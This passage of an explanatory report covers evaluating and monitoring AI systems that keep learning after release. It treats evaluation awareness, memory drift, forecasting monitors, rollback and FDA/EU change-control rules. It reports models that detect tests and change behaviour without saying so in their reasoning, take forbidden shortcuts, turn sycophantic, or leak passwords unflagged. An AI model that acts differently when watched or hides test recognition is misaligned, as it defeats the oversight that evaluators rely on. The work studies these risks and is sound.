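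Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. SEIKOURI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% of the time when told that it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads).

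Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did behave differently when told that it was in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used an environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only reduced the rate from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The comparison used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

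In an online benchmark, a score can therefore change between two versions just because the newer one interprets the test differently. Evaluators can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the bias can raise or lower the score. They can run a sample of the items with several descriptions of the test's purpose, and distrust the score if it depends on the description. A score that stays the same is weaker evidence, since a model may recognise the test whatever the description. The model's written reasoning may not reveal this either. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, researchers who examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Mythos model found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning.

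More realistic tests also help. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to make tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. Evaluators can also replay real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, but OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators usually can't get them because they are private. A developer with both benchmark and live data can track the gap between their results, as OpenAI has begun to do. If CodeBot's benchmark and its labelled live answers give different failure rates for the same kind of request, and the difference grows from version to version, the benchmark is becoming a worse guide to real use.

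### From a stable score to risk in use

Suppose CodeBot scores 80% on its anchor items in every round for six months. If the test hasn't changed and nothing has leaked, this is good evidence that CodeBot hasn't lost much overall ability on such tasks, because a drop of 4 points would probably have shown up. It is weaker evidence about any single skill. CodeBot could have started failing 25 items it used to solve and solving 25 it used to fail, which would leave the score unchanged. If the 25 new failures all involve passwords, the developer has a serious problem. Evaluators should compare results item by item and look for patterns among the new failures.

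A stable score is weaker evidence still about the risk to users, because their requests include kinds that the benchmark doesn't cover. Suppose a separate set of security items matches ordinary requests well, and CodeBot's risk on them is $r$. If a share $u$ of real requests is of kinds that no item represents, the overall risk could be anywhere between

$$(1-u)\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-u)\,r + u.$$

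With $r$ at 2% and $u$ at 5%, the range is 1.9% to 6.9%. To narrow it, the developer has to write items for the missing kinds of request or label a random sample of live answers, because running the same items more often can't help. The missing share will grow again as people find new uses for CodeBot.

The benchmark also tests a single copy of CodeBot with an empty memory. After six months of use, a user's copy has stored their corrections and preferences, and it may behave quite differently from the one the evaluators tested.

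## Systems that learn separately for each user

Suppose a million people use CodeBot, and each has a copy with its own memory. The copies share one set of weights, but each user's corrections and preferences shape the answers that user gets, and every memory changes daily. Testing every version would take a million evaluations a day. The 500 malware prompts in CodeBot's specification alone would require 500 million answers a day, and the results would be out of date the next day. Live labels wouldn't help much either, because the 200 answers that reviewers label each week would come from about 200 different copies.

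A memory profile built from a real user's conversations can change a model's behaviour a lot. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and distilled each student's conversations into a profile. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Without a profile, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers didn't suggest any wrongdoing by the person asking. With a profile, this rate was 45 percentage points higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini, but it didn't change significantly for GPT 5.1. Part of the effect may come from the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile. The figures are averages over users, so they don't show whether a model behaved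 much worse with a few users' profiles than with the rest.

### How an average hides dangerous copies

Suppose 999,000 copies of CodeBot write insecure code 2% of the time and 1,000 copies do so 50% of the time. The average risk is 2.05%, which is within the 3% limit, but a thousand people get insecure code in about half of their answers.

Ten tests are usually enough to recognise such a copy, because it fails at least three of them about 95% of the time, while an ordinary copy does so less than 0.1% of the time. Choosing which copies to test is harder. The table shows the work needed for a 95% chance of testing at least one dangerous copy, if everyone uses CodeBot equally often. The last row covers the case where a program searches every copy's memory for notes about skipping security checks and flags 10,000 copies, including 800 of the dangerous ones.

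| Way of choosing copies | Work needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 3,000 copies, 30,000 tests |
| Label random answers, then test each copy that gave an insecure one | 6,000 labels and 1,200 tests |
| At random from the flagged copies | 36 copies, 360 tests |

The search takes by far the fewest resources, but it misses the 200 dangerous copies that have no telltale note, and it doesn't show how many such copies there are. A random sample of answers is good for estimating total harm, but it overrepresents heavy users and may miss a dangerous copy that its owner seldom uses. The developer could use the search to find dangerous copies and a smaller random sample of copies to estimate how many the search misses. All three methods detect a copy only after it has become dangerous.

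### Testing histories instead of versions

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study trajectories, meaning how a system's behaviour changes as it learns. Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories to find out which behaviours it can develop, how often ordinary use leads to bad ones, and how easily an attacker could cause them. After release, a monitor would forecast how each copy's behaviour will change.

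The simulations would run in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Evaluators could write the inputs in advance, which suits deliberate attacks, or have simulated users react to the system's answers. They could also let the system choose its own next step, such as which tool to use. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark covering 7 domains and 36 types of risk, stores an agent's answers together with biased feedback from simulated users. In its example, an agent learns from one satisfied user that caffeine relieves headaches, and ends up recommending several cups of coffee for a headache.

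The evaluators pause learning at regular intervals, test the copy and then resume learning. Suppose CodeBot's developer simulates 2,000 users for 100 sessions each and tests every copy at the start and after every tenth session. This gives 11 measurements per history. At 500 prompts per measurement, testing takes 11 million answers, about 2% of the number needed to test every user's copy for a single day.

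The developer can train the forecasting monitor on these results with ordinary supervised learning. Each training example consists of a copy's state at one measurement, the sessions that followed, and the result of a later measurement. The eleven measurements in each history form 55 pairs, so 2,000 histories provide 110,000 examples. Pairs from the same history overlap, so the developer should set aside whole histories to check whether the forecast probabilities are calibrated.

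A forecast of this kind already exists for learning within one conversation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, models how Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour changes as examples accumulate in its context. The behaviour changes slowly at first and then rapidly, following an S-shaped curve, and the paper's model predicted this well in held-out cases. But those cases differed in how strongly the researchers had altered Llama's internal activity, and predicting them is much easier than forecasting a new user's next 20 sessions.

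### Following one copy

Dana, a hypothetical penetration tester, breaks into companies' systems with their permission. Like every new copy of the AI system, hers initially helps with 3% of the malware prompts, and the limit is 6%. After 30 sessions, its memory contains several notes that Dana has authorisation and dislikes being asked about it.

The monitor uses this memory to make a forecast, on the assumption that Dana's next 20 sessions will resemble her last 20. About 30% of simulated copies with similar notes and requests went over the limit within 20 sessions, so it forecasts a 30% chance that Dana's copy will too. The developer duplicates her copy, switches off learning in the duplicate and runs the 500 prompts on it. The duplicate helps with 22 (4.4%), up from 15 at release. That rise could be due to chance, so the developer repeats the test at session 40. This time the duplicate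 helps with 29 (5.8%), and the forecast has risen to 60%. The developer can examine the notes before the copy goes over the limit, and the two measurements become training examples from real use.

The forecast depends on what Dana does next, which depends partly on how CodeBot answers her. An attacker could also invent the same job and plant the same notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want the monitor to flag when a copy is becoming less predictable or its history looks like deliberate manipulation.

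### Small differences that grow

Forecasting works only if similar copies with similar experiences stay similar. In a chaotic system they don't, because small differences grow exponentially. This is why weather forecasts fail after a while, even though meteorologists understand the physics.

Suppose two copies of CodeBot have identical histories, except that one user answers a risky shortcut with "great, thanks" and the other says nothing. The first copy saves a note that its user likes shortcuts, takes more of them and collects more praise. If the difference between the copies doubles every $d$ sessions, an initial difference $\delta$ reaches a level $\Delta$ that matters after

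$$t = d \log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

sessions. With a doubling time of five sessions and an initial difference of 1% of $\Delta$, the forecast fails after about 33 sessions. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely would add only 17 more.

There is some evidence of such sensitivity. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numerical form of a prompt given to a 1.5-billion-parameter model with its randomness turned off. In roughly 90% of pairs of answers, the two were identical at first, then differed in one token and quickly diverged. Different wording doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour, since two differently worded refusals are equally safe. A single event can also change behaviour, as the refund seems to have done when one of Shao and colleagues' customer-service agents abruptly got worse.

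Forecasts of CodeBot's weight updates might last longer than the comparison with weather suggests, because CodeBot would start from a pre-trained model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) took pairs of identical networks, slightly changed one network in each pair, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two networks end up with different solutions. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although this varied between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. The differences between networks also didn't grow exponentially, the way they would in a classic chaotic system.

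### End states that testing doesn't find

A system may also have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. CodeBot might become careful with users who praise thoroughness and careless with users who praise speed, and each group's praise would then reinforce the habit. If all the simulated users were patient, every copy in the sandbox would end up careful, and the evaluators would never see the careless outcome.

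Long conversations between models settle into recognisable patterns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final answers fell in a region characteristic of that model, and repeated runs of selected debates ended similarly. Debating a different model could change where its answers ended up. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence, while Claude Haiku influenced others strongly. Testing a model only against itself would therefore miss some of the ways its conversations can end. The experiments measured the style and content of debates, so they don't show that any of the end states were dangerous.

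A developer can prove that a system is sensitive by finding one pair of nearly identical copies that drift far apart, and that another end state exists by finding one history that leads to it. Proving that neither problem exists would require knowledge of every possible history. If 3,000 simulated histories all end well, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 histories of that kind end badly. With a million users, that could still mean up to about 1,000 bad copies. The bound is useful for ordinary users if the simulation resembles them, but it is nearly useless against attackers, who will look for histories that the simulation left out.

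### Memory over many sessions

Researchers have begun to test agents with lasting memory on long histories, and they have to separate the effect of memory from changes in what people ask. For example, in *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a mailbox from the energy company Enron and found that violations accumulated for agents with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

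The researchers replayed the first 200, 400 or more interactions, froze the agent's memory at each point and gave every snapshot the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without the memory and the unsafe content came from the memory. In simulated medical and university offices, violation rates rose to about 30–50% for memory designs that search widely through old records, but stayed at about 10–20% for a design that favours recent ones. In a typical failure, the agent put one patient's details into a reply to another. The researchers had chosen requests that caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

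Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that can use a person's files and command line, including OpenClaw. They added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless conversations about programming to the agents' memories. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed planted passwords more often as the memories grew, and no agent flagged what it had done.

Accuracy can decline as well, even when every stored experience is useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it had solved without memory. It repeatedly condensed correct solutions to those same puzzles into general lessons, and its accuracy fell from 100% to about 54%. In another experiment, coding agents controlled their own memory over 400 steps:

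| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

A test near the peak would have been misleading about all four agents, although Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with memory than without it.

Condensing a set of experiences all at once produced better memories than condensing them in batches. Two users could therefore teach CodeBot the same lessons and still end up with different copies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that the order of events mattered less than their content, except in one design that arranges memories in a tree. How much order matters probably depends on how often a system rewrites its memories.

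Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, compared ten memory systems in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. Every system declined in at least one way. With GPT-4o mini, a system that repeatedly summarised its memory had lost 88% of its facts by session 50. A system that stored the full history lost none, but its accuracy on those facts fell by 37 percentage points as similar entries accumulated, and it gave outdated answers for 57% of the facts that had changed. The wrong answers usually looked normal. Replacing the model that maintains a memory could also damage the memory, so one upgrade could harm many users' memories at once. In the worst case, a memory lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than in a matching run without the replacement.

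### Objections to trajectory evaluation

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that existing monitors, such as output filters, are not enough because a filter may miss new abilities and tendencies or react too late. Zhu and colleagues' results support this, since a filter that checks only the answer can't detect that a plausible value is out of date. But better monitors might reduce the need for forecasts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that checks the retrieved memories before the model answers, and it caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in the university office. Its other scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false.

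Another suggestion is to test the system after every learning step, as researchers do in traditional online learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that a general-purpose system has too many tasks and copies for that. The developer could still test a sample, though. The better argument for forecasting is that it might give the developer time to act before a copy causes harm.

Critics might also say that developers already use fine-tuning and red-teaming to explore what a model could become. These methods leave out information about how people will use the particular system, although red-teamers could close much of the gap by running longer and more realistic histories of use.

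The replies to two further objections are weaker. The first objection is that if users can build new kinds of agent from a released model, nobody can test them all in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that trajectory evaluation is part of the solution, but a developer can't simulate a memory design that no one has invented yet. The second is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaos and multiple end states. They answer that only experiments can settle this. Those experiments are worth running, but developers shouldn't rely on long-range forecasts until the results are in.

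### Designs that are easier to test

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose forms of learning that evaluators can predict. One option is to limit how much experience a copy accumulates. If forecasts are reliable for 33 sessions, CodeBot could delete its notes after 30, and the sandbox would need to cover only short histories. The memory that favours recent records gave steady results, which suggests that this can work. The limit has to apply to the original experience, because otherwise a copy could preserve an old note indefinitely by rewriting it as a new one. However, CodeBot would forget lessons its users still want it to remember.

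Memory that people can read also helps, because a program can search a million text files for worrying notes but not a million sets of altered weights. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends keeping lasting memory minimal, reviewable and revocable by default. Review would still miss some problems. The programming conversations that made agents more likely to expose passwords were harmless, so a reviewer would have had no reason to remove them.

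Developers can also keep the raw records that a copy learns from. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping and condensing their experiences, the agents mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything. An evaluator could also use the raw records to rebuild a faulty memory or check where a lesson came from. But as the records accumulate, the risk of retrieving the wrong one grows.

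A third approach is an update rule that damps differences between copies. Suppose each session shrinks any existing difference to a share $c$ of its size, and different experiences add at most $b$. Two copies that start out the same can then never differ by more than

$$b + cb + c^2b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-c}.$$

With $c$ at 0.9, the limit is ten times the effect of one session. Nobody has shown that a language model's memory follows such a rule, but instructions can push a model toward similar behavior. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had a model repeatedly rewrite its own output. The text's meaning settled when the model was told to paraphrase, but kept drifting throughout the experiment when it was told to negate the text.

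Strong damping would also erase much of what makes a personal copy useful, so a developer might want to apply it only to safety behaviour. Barez's article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes separating stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from components that learn. He acknowledges that the idea is undeveloped, and current models use the same weights for both.

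## Acting on an alarm, and the rules for systems that change after approval

Suppose CodeBot's CUSUM test for insecure code sets off an alarm, which suggests that the risk has jumped from 2% to 5%. If CodeBot gives 480,000 answers a day, that jump would add 14,400 insecure answers daily. The developer therefore has to start acting before anyone can be sure what has happened.

### From the alarm to the restart

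1. Stop learning. The developer pauses weight updates and memory writing while the current version keeps answering. A pause costs little and is easy to undo. It also keeps the system still long enough to measure, and prevents new checkpoints from training on a faulty one's conversations.
2. Confirm the alarm on fresh data. The answers that set it off are a biased sample, since a run of bad luck may be the reason it went off. Reviewers label 500 new answers, expecting about 10 insecure ones if the risk is still 2% and 25 if it is 5%. If they confirm the alarm at 17 or more, each kind of mistake has less than a 4% chance. At ten minutes an answer, ten reviewers need about a day.
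3. Restore an earlier checkpoint, and an earlier state of the memory if necessary.
4. Find the cause.
5. Re-evaluate the repaired version against every limit in the specification, and add a test for the failure that has just occurred.
6. Resume, first with a small share of users and then with learning switched back on. The CUSUM score goes back to zero. The running average should keep the bad period, because it measures the total harm the system has done.

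If the harm is severe, step 3 should come before step 2. Confirming that CodeBot destroys work once in 10,000 tasks could take tens of thousands of trials, and users would lose files in the meantime.

### How sure to be before restoring an old version

Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is real, $C_m$ the cost of leaving a faulty version in use, and $C_f$ the cost of withdrawing a good one. Restoring the old version is the cheaper choice on average when

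$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If each insecure answer costs users $10 on average, a day's delay costs $144,000. If a needless rollback costs $36,000 a day in lost improvements, the developer should restore the old version as soon as the alarm is more than 20% likely to be real.

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how often the monitor is wrong. A monitor that checks 200 answers a week and raises an alarm at 8 insecure ones gives about 2.6 false alarms a year. If the rate of insecure answers really jumps once a year and the monitor catches it, about 28% of alarms are real. That is enough to justify a rollback at these costs, but it wouldn't be if a needless rollback cost as much as a missed fault. With a CUSUM test that gives one false alarm every ten years, about 91% of alarms would be real.

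The formula ignores the risk that people who respond to frequent false alarms may start to ignore the monitor. It also treats a needless rollback as only a loss of money, which is wrong for some products. A false alarm can also harm patients if it returns a medical system to an older version that misses more tumours.

### What to record beforehand

The developer can only restore or investigate what someone has saved. González and colleagues say anyone should be able to reproduce medical software's output from the input and the product version, which is a demanding standard. For CodeBot, "version" must include the weights, system prompt, settings, serving software, retrieved documents and the user's memory at the time of the output. Even then, tiny numerical differences between runs may change some answers.

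Banerjee and Raju would also log the origin and quality of the data, the tools a system could use, the computing power it had, and any restrictions in force at the time. CodeBot's developer also needs to record which conversations went into each checkpoint and which checkpoint wrote each note in a user's memory.

Storage limits how much anyone can keep. If a checkpoint takes up one terabyte, a year of CodeBot's checkpoints takes up nearly 1,800 terabytes. Keeping every checkpoint from the past four weeks and one from each earlier week reduces this to about 184 terabytes. González and colleagues point out that data-protection rules in Europe and the US can also make old training data unavailable, so a manufacturer may be unable to retrain a medical model from scratch.

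### When restoring the old version fails

The world may have changed since the old version was in use. In the invented figures from earlier, restoring the release checkpoint in month six would lower the risk from 4% to 3%, but not to the original 2%. If the right answers have also changed, the old version may do worse than the faulty one. The developer should test the old version on current requests before restoring it.

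Harmful content may also remain in memory. Suppose a faulty checkpoint wrote in CodeBot's memory that thousands of users prefer to skip security checks. After the developer restores the earlier weights, CodeBot will still read those notes and may follow them. Restoring all memory to an earlier state would remove the notes, but also everything useful that users have taught CodeBot since. If each note records which checkpoint wrote it, the developer can delete only the faulty checkpoint's notes. But CodeBot may already have condensed some of them into newer notes, so each new note has to keep the records of the notes it draws on.

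The pool of training data needs the same treatment, or the next checkpoint will learn the fault again from old conversations. A rollback also can't repair code that users have already installed. Four weeks at the higher risk would give users about 400,000 additional insecure answers, and the developer would have to use the logs to find and warn the people who received them.

### Finding the cause

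The most direct method is to replace one part of the system at a time and run each combination on the same requests. Here are some invented results for CodeBot:

| System | Insecure code |
|---|---|
| Current version | 5.0% |
| Current version with the release weights | 4.8% |
| Current version with the release system prompt | 5.1% |
| Current version with an empty memory | 2.2% |
| Release version | 2.1% |

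The memory is clearly responsible here. But if two faults can each cause the harm alone, fixing only one leaves the harm in place, so this method finds neither. The developer should then start from the release version and add the new parts one at a time. This second method misses changes that are harmful only in combination, as OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o seem to have been. Using both methods covers both cases.

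If the weights are responsible, the developer can find the checkpoint where the problem began with a binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle checkpoint of the remaining range. Four weeks of updates produce 136 checkpoints, and eight tests are enough to find the first bad one. With 1,000 scored answers per test, that takes 8,000 answers instead of the 136,000 needed to test every checkpoint. The search assumes that the risk rose once and stayed high, so it can't identify a single cause if the risk rose gradually over many small updates.

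### CENTRY's estimate of which component is responsible

Replacing parts requires control of the system. CENTRY, which Banerjee and Raju proposed in November 2026, is meant to identify the source of a risk from the system's observable behaviour. It distinguishes three sources: the datasets, the hardware and the model. After each interaction, it would do the following:

1. Compare the interaction $y_t$ with its own prediction and compute the surprise, $-\ln \Pr(y_t \mid \text{history})$.
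2. Estimate a hidden risk state for each component. These states change slowly, while a fourth one absorbs the ordinary ups and downs of conversation.
3. Turn each estimate into a rating between 0 and 1 and compare it with that component's limit.
4. Choose an intervention, such as blocking a data source or replacing the model, and update its own predictions.

Banerjee and Raju give the example of an assistant that advises clinicians on medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, it replies that no special review is needed and cites no source. CENTRY had given such a confident answer a 4% chance, so the surprise is 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5. The ratings are 0.977 for the datasets, 0.011 for the hardware and 0.036 for the model, against limits of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. CENTRY disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may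 give a confident answer. It then predicts that the dataset rating will fall to about 0.02.

The authors chose all the inputs to this example, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested CENTRY experimentally on large AI systems or benchmarks. Their evidence consists of theorems, many of which need strong assumptions. One result limits the chance of blaming the wrong component to

$$7\,e^{-s^2/8},$$

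where $s$ is the size of the fault's effect on behaviour, in standard deviations of the background noise. The effect has to be about 6.3 standard deviations before this bound falls below 5%. The result also assumes that only one component is at fault and that each component affects behaviour in a separate way. Bad data and a bad model can both produce the same insecure code, so CodeBot might not satisfy that assumption.

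CENTRY would learn the links between behaviour and causes from a database of past incidents and controlled experiments. A new case would stay provisional until outside evidence supported the explanation for it, so that CENTRY didn't learn from its own guesses. Building that database would require the same one-part-at-a-time experiments that CodeBot's developer can already run. For now, those experiments are a better tool than CENTRY for anyone with access to the system.

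### Change control plans in the United States

Regulators have to decide which changes a developer may make without asking again. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. The agency published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) in December 2024 and issued the current version (2025) the following August. The guidance itself is not binding, but the law behind it is. The 2024 text describes three parts, which the current version keeps:

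- A description of each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically, how often, and whether it will be the same on every device.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type, accepting images from a new make of scanner, and adapting the device to a particular group within the approved population. A plan can't include a change to the device's intended use. A manufacturer also usually needs a new submission for a significant change that the plan doesn't list, a listed change that doesn't follow the protocol, or a change to the plan itself. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may face seizure of the device or a court order.

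The testing rules guard against bio-creep and against repeating a test until a bad update passes. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If an update fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

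The FDA's text allows for updates that range from yearly to continuous. The agency says it will consider plans for automatic updates, but calls this an evolving area and suggests setting boundaries on what they may change. A short list of specific, testable changes suits a scanner program much better than an assistant like CodeBot, whose developer can't list in advance what users will teach it.

### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

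The AI Act became law in the European Union in August 2024. Its main provisions on systems that keep learning apply only to those it classes as high-risk:

- Article 15 covers feedback loops. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.
- Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.
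- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written monitoring plan.

The high-risk requirements have not started to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment bodies. According to the National Law Review, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original start date for stand-alone systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

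Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15 (in section 2). Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections, but they can have little practical effect before the new dates because section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

The rules for devices may change again before 2028. The new regulation lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the rules on medical devices and amend the Act's list of product laws.

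### General-purpose models and the laboratories' own triggers

A coding assistant like CodeBot would probably not be high-risk under the Act, but the model behind it might come under separate rules for general-purpose AI. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to submit a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe a change has materially undermined that explanation, for example because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

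The code doesn't set a numerical threshold for "materially", so developers have considerable room for judgement. But changes are judged against the explanation in the report, so small updates that wouldn't undermine it individually still count once their combined effect does.

The laboratories have set their own triggers. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's performance in risky fields had improved as much as it would with four times the effective computing power, or when six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in how people could use a model that made the existing safety reports inapplicable. Companies revise these documents often, so these versions may not be their policies in December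 2026.

With a new checkpoint every five hours, a six-month trigger would allow about 880 updates between assessments. The triggers were also designed mainly to catch dangerous capabilities. CodeBot could start refusing much less often without becoming more capable, so a developer would need a separate trigger for a drop in refusals, such as the limits in CodeBot's specification.

### A radiology system retrained every quarter

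González and colleagues use the example of software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on chest scans. Suppose the original version finds 90% of clots, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it every quarter on scans from the hospitals that use it. Under the manufacturer's plan, no update's detection rate may be three or more percentage points below that of either the original or the latest version. If the two versions being compared give different results for 6% of patients with clots, the manufacturer needs scans from about 410 such patients to give an equally good update an 80% chance of passing each comparison. If one scan in ten shows a clot, the manufacturer must collect about 4,100 scans and keep them out of training.

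The first update finds 92% of clots and the second 94%, and both pass. The third finds 90%, the same as the original but four points worse than the version in use, so it fails. The table shows how the rules would treat this and other changes. The EU column assumes that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply and that the medical device rules don't require a separate review.

| Proposed change | United States, with an authorised plan | EU, under the AI Act |
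|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining that passes both comparisons | release and record it | release without a new assessment |
| Planned retraining that fails against the latest version | record the failure and keep the old version | keep the old version if the documentation includes the same test |
| Scans from a new make of scanner listed in the plan | release after testing | release after testing |
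| Detecting a second disease | new submission | new assessment |

In December 2026, the manufacturer can use this approach in the US but can't yet rely on Article 43 in Europe. Until August 2028, the manufacturer works mainly under the Medical Device Regulation. A notified body, a private organisation that assesses products under EU law, must approve changes that could affect safety or performance. González and colleagues report that in July 2023 only seven of 35 notified bodies offered an audit within a year. At that pace, the manufacturer could have four new versions ready before a notified body assessed the first.

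The retraining could also create the kind of loop that Article 15 addresses. Suppose the training labels come from radiologists' reports, and radiologists correct only half of the software's mistakes. If the software misses 10% of clots, 5% of all scans with clots will enter the training data labeled as healthy, and the next version will learn to miss similar clots. The manufacturer could have some radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's result, and use that sample to test the software and correct the labels.

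González and colleagues note that no rule defines when an update is due or who should notice that performance has become unreliable, and that once it has, the product must be withdrawn until someone updates it. After an alarm between quarters, having the previous version ready would help only if that version still worked on the hospital's current patients and scanners.

### Approval in advance or continuous certification

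Advance approval makes a manufacturer commit to its tests before it sees the results, and removes the delay that discourages updates. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data, so the older practice of reviewing each change probably left many outdated models in use. But a plan approved in advance covers only what someone foresaw. For example, OpenAI would probably not have put a sycophancy test in a plan for GPT-4o.

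Under continuous certification, a system would keep its approval only while current evidence showed that its risk was acceptable. Unlike a rule that applies only to updates, continuous certification would also cover a rise in risk caused by changes in users' requests. Banerjee and Raju support this general approach, arguing that risk assessment can't end at deployment. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating as a security model for AI.

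The practical objection is that certification would depend on monitors that are slow and sometimes wrong. CodeBot gets about six human labels per checkpoint, far too few to certify each one. A regulator that tested 1,000 sound devices every month with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly suspend about 50 each time. An anytime-valid test that limits each device's chance of a false alarm to 1% a year would wrongly suspend at most about ten a year, but would take longer to catch devices that had become dangerous.

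The two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests, since the FDA's plans may include monitoring in real use and Article 72 requires it. The main disagreement is over what should happen when monitoring finds a problem that no plan covers. For a device with a narrow purpose and quarterly updates, an approved plan with a monitor that can suspend it seems workable today. For a general assistant that changes every few hours, regulators would have to approve limits on its behaviour instead of a list of changes, and would need independent access to data showing whether it stays within those limits.
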